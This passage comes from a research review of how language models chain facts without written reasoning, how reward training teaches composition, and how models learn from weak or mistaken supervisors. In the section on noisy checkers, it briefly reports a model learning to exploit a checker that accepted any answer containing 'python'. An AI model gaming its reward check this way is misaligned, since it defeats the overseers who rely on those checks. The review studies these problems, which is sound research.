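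Recalling facts from memory is a large part of the difficulty. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt listing all the possible facts for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Familiar facts were also sometimes easier to combine. On two-hop questions using facts that Greenblatt expected models to remember more readily, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A fact's obscurity may therefore affect whether a model can use it in the middle of a chain, even when the model can recall it on its own.

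Newer models can follow longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One series of questions starts from an airport that bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version describes the city that the airport serves less directly than the one before:

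| The airport serves | Astra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The evidence is informal and comes from 24 handwritten questions, with each percentage based on 20 to 50 attempts at the same question. A model can also skip steps, for example by guessing Belgrade as soon as the Danube comes up, because only a few capitals lie on that river.

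Astra does even better when it doesn't have to recall the facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra solved every problem in a lookup task with up to ten hops, still without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 got 63% on the same task.

Subramani suspects that Astra improved because it runs some of its layers more than once. A network that does this can look up facts stored in its early layers again, which would get around the problem of finding Hay too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also proposes repeated layers as a remedy. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to repeated layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a larger model would also do more of its computation without writing it down. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is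 right.

Longer latent chains are harder for a supervisor to check. If a model writes that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono, the supervisor can look up each claim separately. If the model writes only "Yoko Ono", the supervisor has to work out the chain independently, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model got every step right. In the airport question, a model could pick the wrong inventor and still name the right element if the two surnames have the same number of letters.

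## Does reinforcement learning teach deeper composition?

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate complete worked solutions to small multiplication problems, but it still failed on larger ones. Reinforcement learning from checked answers instead trains a model on chains of thought it has written itself, making the ones that reach correct answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning could help with long chains for two reasons. First, a model trained to imitate correct solutions always continues from correct steps in training, but when it works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, including its mistakes. Practising on its own chains prepares it for that. Second, the reward depends on the whole chain, so a model that can do every step gets no reward unless it also carries each result over to the next.

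### Why some attempts must succeed

GRPO scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem:

```
score = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight attempts are wrong, the model learns as little as it would if all eight were right, even if one of the wrong attempts failed only at the last step.

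Long chains make this likely. If a model gets each part right half the time, it solves a two-part chain in 25% of attempts, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 90% of the time. With ten parts, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so all eight attempts almost always fail. But if practice on short chains raises the success rate on each part to 80%, at least one of eight attempts at a ten-part chain succeeds 60% of the time. Training on short problems can therefore make the model succeed often enough on longer ones to earn reward.

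### From two functions to four

The clearest evidence that rewards can teach composition comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or removing some of them, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve problems with the definitions in the prompt, then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorize what each function does.

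In the second stage, the model practised nesting functions from one group, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used combinations of functions from the other group.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct two-function solutions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

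Rewarding correct answers on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15% and somewhat improved it on five-function problems. Rewarding correct answers on single-function problems raised accuracy on those problems to about 90% but barely improved it on longer chains.

Imitation did poorly even though the model imitated its own successful chains, so the benefit of reinforcement learning can't come only from letting the model find solutions that suit it. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, and it collects new attempts throughout training.

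Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found the same pattern in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a small transformer pretrained on chains of simple symbol replacements. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers helped only at first, while training it with rewards continued to improve it.

The skill that Yuan and colleagues' model learned still weakened with depth. The model solved 64% of two-function problems, which corresponds to getting each function right about 80% of the time. At that rate, it would solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems, about two to three times as many as it did. Many of the remaining errors had little to do with composition, though. After training, 55% of the failures came from getting a single function wrong. The model much more rarely ignored or misread part of the nesting.

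Some researchers doubt that models learn anything new from rewards. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites evidence that the original model often catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem. In that case, the reward elicits an existing ability by making rare successes common. Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests mostly use problems the original model could already solve some of the time. In their experiment, rewards greatly improved results on problems that the original model almost never solved even with many attempts, and Abdulsalam and colleagues report the same.

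### Making long problems out of short ones

Someone who can label only short problems can sometimes combine them into longer ones without finding any new answers. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, link two mathematics problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this sum X and define Y as 6 less than X, so Y is 1. They then replace a 1 in the second problem with Y. The second problem's answer stays the same, so the existing label still works, but the model has to solve the first problem to reach it.

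Xu and colleagues wanted harder problems because the existing ones soon became too easy. When they trained Qwen3-4B on 12,000 competition problems, the share it solved in all eight attempts rose from near zero to more than half within 50 training steps, and later to about 75%. The model no longer learned anything from these problems. It failed every attempt on only about 5% of problems.

They trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three:

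| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

On six standard tests of mathematics and science, the smallest model averaged 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on the same number of linked pairs. It averaged only 24.8% after training on prompts that contained two unlinked problems. Unlinked pairs require about as much work as linked ones but add no depth, so extra work alone can't explain the benefit of linking.

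The final answer was also a good check on the first half of the chain. Only 0.43% of attempts reached the right final answer with a wrong value for the first problem. That is far lower than the share of correct products in which Dziri and colleagues found an intermediate error, probably because a wrong value for Y usually changes the final answer.

This method can reward long chains when only the short problems have labels. But the prompt states exactly how the parts fit together, so chained exercises give little practice at working out what the parts are, which someone proving a new theorem has to do.

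### When practice does not carry over

By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025), which presents a set of mathematics tests, reports that models trained with rewards on two separate skills often solved more than 69% of problems on those skills, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. The exceptions involved closely related skills.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with data structures, the ways programs organize information. A simple task is to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on whole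 sequences, with problems of size 5 to 10, and tested both on sizes up to 30.

Practice on single operations barely improved performance on longer tasks, especially when insertions alternated with deletions. Practice on sequences did improve it, and helped with single operations about as much as practising them alone. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. All the models did single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the model that had practised only those soon fell to near zero on the full task as problems grew. The model that had practised full tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with size.

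He and colleagues explain this with a bound on how often a model fails at a chain:

```
P(failure) ≤ C × e
```

Here e is the error rate on single operations, and C depends on how well training on single operations covers the situations that come up in a chain. If training covers them in the same proportions, C equals the number of steps, so a model with an error rate of 1% fails on at most 30% of 30-step chains. If one situation is five times rarer in training than in the chains, C rises to 150 and the bound becomes 150%, which guarantees nothing. Deciding which branch to work on next may never come up in single-step practice, so even a perfect score on single steps doesn't guarantee success on chains.

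Generalizing from chains to single operations is easier, because a model that usually gets whole chains right must also usually get the first operation in each one right.

He and colleagues saw the same contrast when models had to call software tools. This is weaker evidence about depth, because their longer tasks required several parallel calls, none of which depended on another's result.

### Did the model already know how to combine?

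In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), rewards on chains taught models composition only if they had already imitated shorter chains. Qwen2.5-1.5B first imitated worked solutions to arithmetic problems modulo 11, with code names for the numbers, then practised with rewards on chains of three to five parts. The practice worked well if the imitated solutions included chains of two parts. Without those, it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part.

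Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Comparing what each model practised resolves most of the apparent conflict:

| Source | Practice with rewards | Effect on chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *OMEGA* | Single skills | Rarely any |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Little |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two-function chains | Large gain, also on longer chains |
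| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of 3–5 parts, none imitated before | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of 3–5 parts, after imitating pairs | Large gain |

The models in the first three rows were never rewarded for combining anything. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before its two-function practice, so it must have solved some two-function problems and earned rewards during that practice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' training, which failed in the fifth row, went straight to chains of at least three parts, where a model with no experience of chains may never have succeeded.

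Qu tested this explanation with three small models on artificial tasks. Models that could reliably do every part did not improve if no complete solution turned up during training. Imitating a modest number of examples that combined the parts produced the first successes, and rewards then led to large gains.

This is probably the right explanation, but the two original experiments also differ in model size and task. A direct test would be to reward Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model for two-part chains before moving on to longer ones. If that worked, imitation wouldn't be essential. Either way, a supervisor who can solve two-part problems could give the model what it needs to get started.

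### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues comes close to testing weak supervision, because they rewarded the model on either short or long problems and compared the results on long ones. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a given number, and in the other half it had to find the starting number from the result. The model had imitated solutions that worked forwards and backwards, without learning which method suits which problem.

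| Practice with rewards | Find the result | Find the starting number | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| Problems with 2–5 steps | 91.5% | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Problems with 6–9 steps | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

All the test problems had 6–9 steps. Training on short problems recovered 27% of the supervision gap overall, with 83% recovered for finding the result and only 8% for finding the starting number. Short problems were enough to teach the model which method to use. That was nearly all it needed to find the result, because it could already work forwards through many steps. To find the starting number, it had to work backwards through six or more steps, which it couldn't yet do, and short problems hardly helped.

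A model that had imitated only backward solutions got slightly worse with practice on short problems, falling from 24.5% to 18.4%. It could already solve nearly all the short problems that suited its method, so it had little left to learn from rewards. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the short problems were still difficult for the model, which may be why practicing on them helped more.

### Depth, shape and length

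In Countdown, the solver gets a few numbers and must combine all of them to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for combining string functions also helped it combine steps in Countdown, provided it had learned the basic Countdown skills.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to separate length from structure. They rewarded Qwen2.5 models for solving puzzles with three or four numbers, with equal practice on every pattern of solution. The table shows how often solutions to four-number puzzles were correct, for three patterns whose last operation is a division:

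| Example pattern | Depth | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 2 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| (A + B × C) ÷ D | 3 | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 3 | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Each pattern has three operations, so the number of operations can't explain these differences. The shallow pattern was easiest for every model. Park and colleagues argue that the last pattern is hard because it requires planning ahead: the model has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the complicated part. That explanation fits the smallest model best. In the larger models, the last two patterns differ by at most three points, and for subtraction the largest model did slightly better on the pattern that requires more planning.

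Park and colleagues conclude that structure limits models more than length does, but length still mattered a lot. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 98% of four-number puzzles within 32 attempts, compared with 75% of five-number puzzles and 45% of six-number puzzles. Some of that decline may come from deeper patterns, and some from the larger number of expressions to search through.

The models also learned patterns that were missing from training. Park and colleagues removed every puzzle based on A ÷ B + C or any of its four-number extensions. The smallest model still learned to use the three-number pattern correctly, and then the longer ones. This is more than repeating a known procedure. However, the original model could already produce these patterns but rarely used them for the right puzzles.

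On SCAN, the set of simple commands that Lake and Baroni introduced, rewards helped much less. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested models on commands that required more actions than any in training. A simple right-or-wrong reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 11.9% to 18.5%. Partial credit for the right actions and the right structure raised it to 23.4%, only slightly above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's best network reached in 2017. Fu and Liu also had to begin with imitation because training with rewards alone was unstable.

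### The same problem in different words

Training on short problems may help with long ones only if the two look alike. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that training on small planning graphs helped with larger ones, but its main experiments kept the problems the same and changed how the prompt presented them. Each prompt described a plan in ordinary language, as a graph or as Python code, and the model had to find the shortest time needed to finish it.

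In one plan for buying headphones, looking for models takes 15 minutes. Reading reviews, which takes 15 minutes, and watching a video, which takes 10, can then happen at the same time. Adding the headphones to the cart takes 1 minute and paying takes 3. The shortest time is 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes. A model trained only on graphs added up all the steps and answered 44.

Reinforcement learning worked best within one format, but its advantage over imitation shrank when the format changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone. Reversing the order lowered this to 43.1%. A supervisor should therefore not expect practice on formal exercises to prepare a model for long problems in everyday language, unless the model also practises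 some of those problems.

### Does it help to order problems by depth?

If a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, it makes sense to start with short chains and lengthen them gradually. Xu and colleagues tried this with their smallest model. Its average score across the six tests was 28.1% after training on single problems, 34.4% after further training on linked pairs and 36.4% after chains of three. Training on chains of three from the start gave only 29.8%, slightly less than training on pairs from the start.

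Part of the gain may come from longer training, since each stage added to the one before. Xu and colleagues also didn't test the reverse order, which worked worst in Liu and colleagues' experiments with shortened problems.

A more precise schedule added little. When Xu and colleagues used linked pairs to replace only the problems that the model always solved, the average was 30.4%, compared with 30.3% for using linked pairs throughout.

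Ordering training problems by depth still requires correct answers at each depth. A program can check a Countdown solution of any length, and the labels for linked problems come from the problems they combine. For most other long problems, the supervisor would have to stop at the greatest depth they can check.

### Chains of obscure facts

None of these experiments tested whether practice with well-known facts helps a model combine obscure ones. In the arithmetic and data-structure tasks, the prompt contained nearly everything the model needed. The model did have to recall Yuan and colleagues' functions from memory, but it had first practised all 25 intensively, and a fact that appears once or twice in pretraining gets no such practice.

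Xu and colleagues found that training on linked pairs raised average scores by 3.6 to 14.3 points on mathematics tests, depending on the model, but by only 0.7 to 2.9 points on two tests that cover more specialized knowledge. This is a hint that rewards teach models to combine things better without teaching them new facts. But the training problems were all mathematical, so mathematics scores would probably have improved most anyway.

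Rare facts could also make rewards scarce on short chains. If a model recalls each of three facts in one attempt out of ten, it gets all three right once in 1,000 attempts, so all eight attempts in a group will almost always fail. Rewarding correct answers to single-fact questions first might help, since Yang and colleagues found that rewards can strengthen a model's recall of facts it sometimes produces.

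In the closest existing test, Yu and colleagues trained a model on questions about historical events, but they used only dates that the model already knew reliably. To test obscure facts, researchers would need to reward a model on short chains of famous facts and then test it on long chains of rare ones, after checking that it can recall each rare fact on its own.

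## What happens when the training labels contain the supervisor's mistakes?

Suppose a supervisor is labeling years as leap or ordinary but doesn't know that most century years are ordinary. The supervisor marks 1700, 1800 and 1900 as leap years, and a model can reproduce every label by learning the incorrect rule that leap years are the ones divisible by four. Another supervisor knows the correct rule but accidentally mislabels one year in twenty. This produces many more mistakes, but no simple rule fits them, so with enough labels the model will probably learn the correct rule.

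Careless mistakes like these are random and can average out, but mistakes that come from ignorance are systematic. They fall on the hard cases and go in the same direction each time, so a model can learn to copy them.

For random errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give a simple formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies:

```
J = 1 - (share of wrong answers rewarded) - (share of right answers refused)
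```

If a checker rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.5, so the model gets half the signal it would get from a correct checker. It learns nothing when J is 0, and it learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. In practice, random errors mostly slow learning down, though they can also lower the final accuracy. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In one experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

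Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast between two equally accurate sets of labels. The student model became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes in them were random, but hardly improved on them when the mistakes were easy for it to imitate.

### A weak model as the supervisor

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used models of vastly different sizes from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on a task using correct labels for half of the data, then used it to label the other half. They trained a large model on those labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of it on correct labels.

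Performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the correctly trained strong model that the student closes:

```
            student's accuracy - supervisor's accuracy
recovered = ------------------------------------------
            accuracy with correct labels - supervisor's accuracy
```

In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of pictures correctly, supplied the training labels for a newer network. The newer network reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own with correct labels, or 58%. A still better network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. It was more accurate than the first but recovered only 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%, because its accuracy with correct labels was so much higher.

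A score of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative score means it is worse. These percentages aren't comparable to supervision gap recovered, the measure for easy training data, because that measure sets 0% at the model's accuracy with no examples.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Higher |
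| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Lower |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

These 2023 results were the first of their kind, and Burns and colleagues also found ways to improve on them. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confident answers, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they improved results by using a series of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one.

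The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it fitted those mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes.

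In most theories of why students surpass their supervisors, something must keep the student from learning all the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a 2024 theory in which the student cannot fit them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites other explanations, including early stopping and restrictions on what the student can learn during training.

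If that is right, a student that is good at imitating its supervisor should gain much less. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing. They expect future models to be good at predicting what people would say, so human mistakes could be easier to copy than a small model's.

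### Easy chess puzzles with correct labels

In an appendix to the same paper, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy problems with correct labels. The problems are puzzles from a chess website, and their Elo ratings rise when people fail to solve them. The models trained on correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then were tested on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

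Training on easy puzzles improved accuracy on the test set as a whole, often including puzzles rated 1500 or more. On the hard puzzles, though, the models did about as well as without training, or slightly worse. Their abilities had shifted towards easy puzzles. Wrong labels can't explain this, so a supervisor who labels only what they know can still fail to improve a model on the hardest problems.

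The ratings measure difficulty imperfectly because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the first. Burns and colleagues also sorted language questions by the smallest model that reliably answered them. Adding harder questions usually helped too, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones.

### Do language tasks and chess stand for knowledge and depth?

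Most of the language tasks don't need rare facts, so comparing their results with those for chess doesn't support the hypothesis that weak supervision copes better with obscure facts than with long reasoning. These tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, and whether two sentences mean the same. A few of the language tasks, such as the science questions in SciQ, do test knowledge, but Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their detailed results, so nobody else can compare those tasks with the rest.

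*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports later results for SciQ. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters recovered 56% and 49% of the gap when supervised by a model with 1.8 billion. SciQ questions test science knowledge, but the supervisor already got 83.8% of them right, so they can hardly be obscure.

Chess is a better stand-in for depth, since the best move depends on the replies to it. But the models had to name the move without a chain of thought, and their pretraining data included games by good players. A model can therefore find some moves by recognising a familiar position. The language tasks also had only two possible answers, so guessing was right half the time, while a chess position allows many moves. Some of the difference between the two results may be unrelated to either kind of difficulty.

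### Leaving out the reasoning

Mathematical word problems are a more direct test of multi-step reasoning. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that training on all of a weak model's solutions, which had worked for classification, fell short on GSM8K and MATH. In one of their problems, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15 instead of 25, so a student trained to imitate its solution would be trained to skip a step.

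Shi and colleagues compared supervision with and without written reasoning. When the supervision included reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

| Test and labels | Weak supervisor | Student | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, with chain of thought | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K, answers only | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% | −6% |
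| MATH, with chain of thought | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36% |

Without a chain of thought, the strong model scored below its weak teacher on GSM8K by about 13 problems out of 1,319. That gap could be chance, but the strong model clearly gained nothing. Shi and colleagues report that it also fell below its teacher on MATH, where it scored 11.4%. The size of that shortfall is unclear, because the other two scores in the comparison are identical to those for GSM8K and don't produce the −31.8% printed beside them.

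Shi and colleagues attribute this to the missing steps, because a strong model can learn how to break a problem down from a chain of thought even if the result is wrong. But about 85% of the supervisor's answers were wrong without a chain of thought, compared with 25% with one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing steps from that of the extra mistakes.

Filtering helped much more than adding a chain of thought did on GSM8K. Shi and colleagues had the weak model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which at least 70% of its answers agreed. This raised the share recovered from 7% to 99% on GSM8K and from 36% to 113% on MATH. (The share can exceed 100% because training on the standard solutions doesn't always give the best results.) Stricter filters did worse. On MATH, requiring all ten answers to agree lowered the share to −13%, partly because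 strict filtering removes hard questions. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

To get the hard questions back, Shi and colleagues had the newly trained student label the discarded questions, again keeping only consistent answers. This raised the share recovered to about 120% on both tests. However, these figures are for the best of several cutoffs, which a supervisor couldn't identify without correct answers.

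### Flawed solutions to whole problems, or correct solutions to parts?

A supervisor who can't reliably solve a long problem can attempt it anyway and accept many errors, or split it into parts they can solve. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared these options using problems from competitions, entrance exams and college courses. A model split each problem into two or three easier ones, whose solutions came from the original solution. In a small sample, the original solutions averaged 13 steps and the solutions to the easier problems averaged six.

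They then replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct solutions with wrong ones and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. Training on full solutions consistently worked better. A model trained on full solutions, 90% of which had wrong final answers, scored about 11 points higher on MATH than one trained on partial solutions, 10% of which were wrong. On several tests, models trained on mostly wrong full solutions even beat models trained on partial solutions that were all correct.

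That seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that easy data can be the better choice when hard labels contain more mistakes. But their labels were single answers to multiple-choice questions. A wrong label of that kind is useless, while a long solution with a wrong final answer can contain mostly correct steps.

He, Yin and Peng therefore checked the individual steps in 60 wrong solutions from each of several teacher models. They counted a step as wrong only if it was illogical or irrelevant, so a step that correctly used a wrong number from an earlier step did not count.

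The next table shows accuracy after training on full solutions from three teachers, together with the same set of partial solutions. For every teacher, at least 80% of the full solutions had wrong final answers.

| Teacher | Wrong steps | MATH | Olympic-Arena | SAT-Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 46.8% | 19.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.2% | 31.2% | 12.2% | 54.5% |
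| Command-R (March 2024) | 62.6% | 24.6% | 5.2% | 47.7% |

The error rate of final answers hides these differences because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. If each step has an independent 11.7% chance of being wrong, only about 20% of 13-step solutions will contain no errors, even though 88% of the steps are right. A student trained by imitation learns from every step, so it can still learn a lot from solutions that contain errors.

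The teachers also differed in writing style and in which problems they solved, so the step error rate may not explain the whole gap. The main teachers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were stronger than the student, so the experiment isn't quite a test of weak supervision. A person who can't solve olympiad problems may get far more than 12% of the steps wrong.

Training on both kinds of solution was slightly better still. When half of the full solutions were wrong, adding mostly correct partial solutions raised average accuracy on five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%.

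### When a wrong answer earns a reward

In reinforcement learning from checked answers, the supervisor supplies only the final answer, so a wrong label comes with no correct steps for the model to learn from. But the model writes its own solutions, and a wrong label can lead to a reward only if a solution reaches the same wrong answer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. Suppose the right answer is 25 but the label is 4,000. If none of the model's eight attempts gives 4,000, it learns nothing from the problem. If the label is 15 and two attempts reach 15 by leaving out a doubling step, training rewards those two and penalises the correct ones.

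They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

| Wrong labels in training | Inactive | Active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Only active labels made the model worse than before training. With inactive ones, the model still learned less because it wasted its attempts on those problems. The difference was larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the model averaged 57.2% when half the labels were wrong and inactive, and 49.1% when half were wrong and active.

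Early in training, the model improved at about the same rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, because what it learned from the correctly labelled ones carried over to the rest. Yang, Zhu and colleagues used this to repair labels. They replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong labels were inactive, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were active. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, accuracy with repair was only 25.1%.

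Some earlier claims that models can learn from wrong answers were too optimistic. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a dataset of supposedly wrong labels and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, a model trained only on wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, than a model trained on correct labels. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

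Real human mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 62% of which contained errors. Five models were 5–12 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### When pretraining has covered the subject

How much poor supervision harms a model also depends on what the model had already learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics, science, and graph puzzles that require following an algorithm and are rare in pretraining data. The training sets had too few problems, wrong labels, or no labels. They gave each model only problems it could solve sometimes but not always.

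With few problems, they trained models on just eight, using correct labels. The table gives the gain on other problems up to the point where the model's reward in training stopped rising:

| Test | Model | Updates until then | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Hard science problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 points |
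| Hard science problems | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 1.8 points |
| Largest Island (a graph puzzle) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 points |
| Largest Island (a graph puzzle) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 1.8 points |

The Llama models quickly memorised the eight answers, while the Qwen models took longer to do so and learned more that carried over to other problems. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models did almost as well with eight problems as with 2,048, whereas the Llama models needed at least 512. On Quantum Lock, another graph puzzle, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen.

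These gains partly reflect the models' different starting points, since the Qwen models were base models and the Llama models had already learned to follow instructions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points, though the puzzles can't have taught it much mathematics. It probably learned to set out an answer properly, as Llama-2-70b did from a few solved GSM8K problems.

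Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with all of them correct. The Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, but they got worse on graph puzzles with 50% wrong. Llama got worse on mathematics and science with 50% wrong. Its reward during training on mathematics was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

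This is greater than the tolerance Yang, Zhu and colleagues found for active labels. One likely reason is that they chose a new wrong answer from the model's latest attempts each time, so the label could always reward a mistake. By contrast, a fixed wrong answer stops doing harm once the model no longer gives it.

With no labels, the reward came from the model itself. Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. A more general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 updates because it had learned to give the same output every time. Rewarding a model for being certain of its answer eventually made every model collapse.

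### Reasoning that supports the answer

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so trying too few approaches doesn't seem to explain why some models fail. Rahman and colleagues point to reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. On mathematics, another model judged that far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's followed from the written reasoning. It found less difference on science and graph puzzles, where the better predictor was how many different approaches a model took among its faithful solutions.

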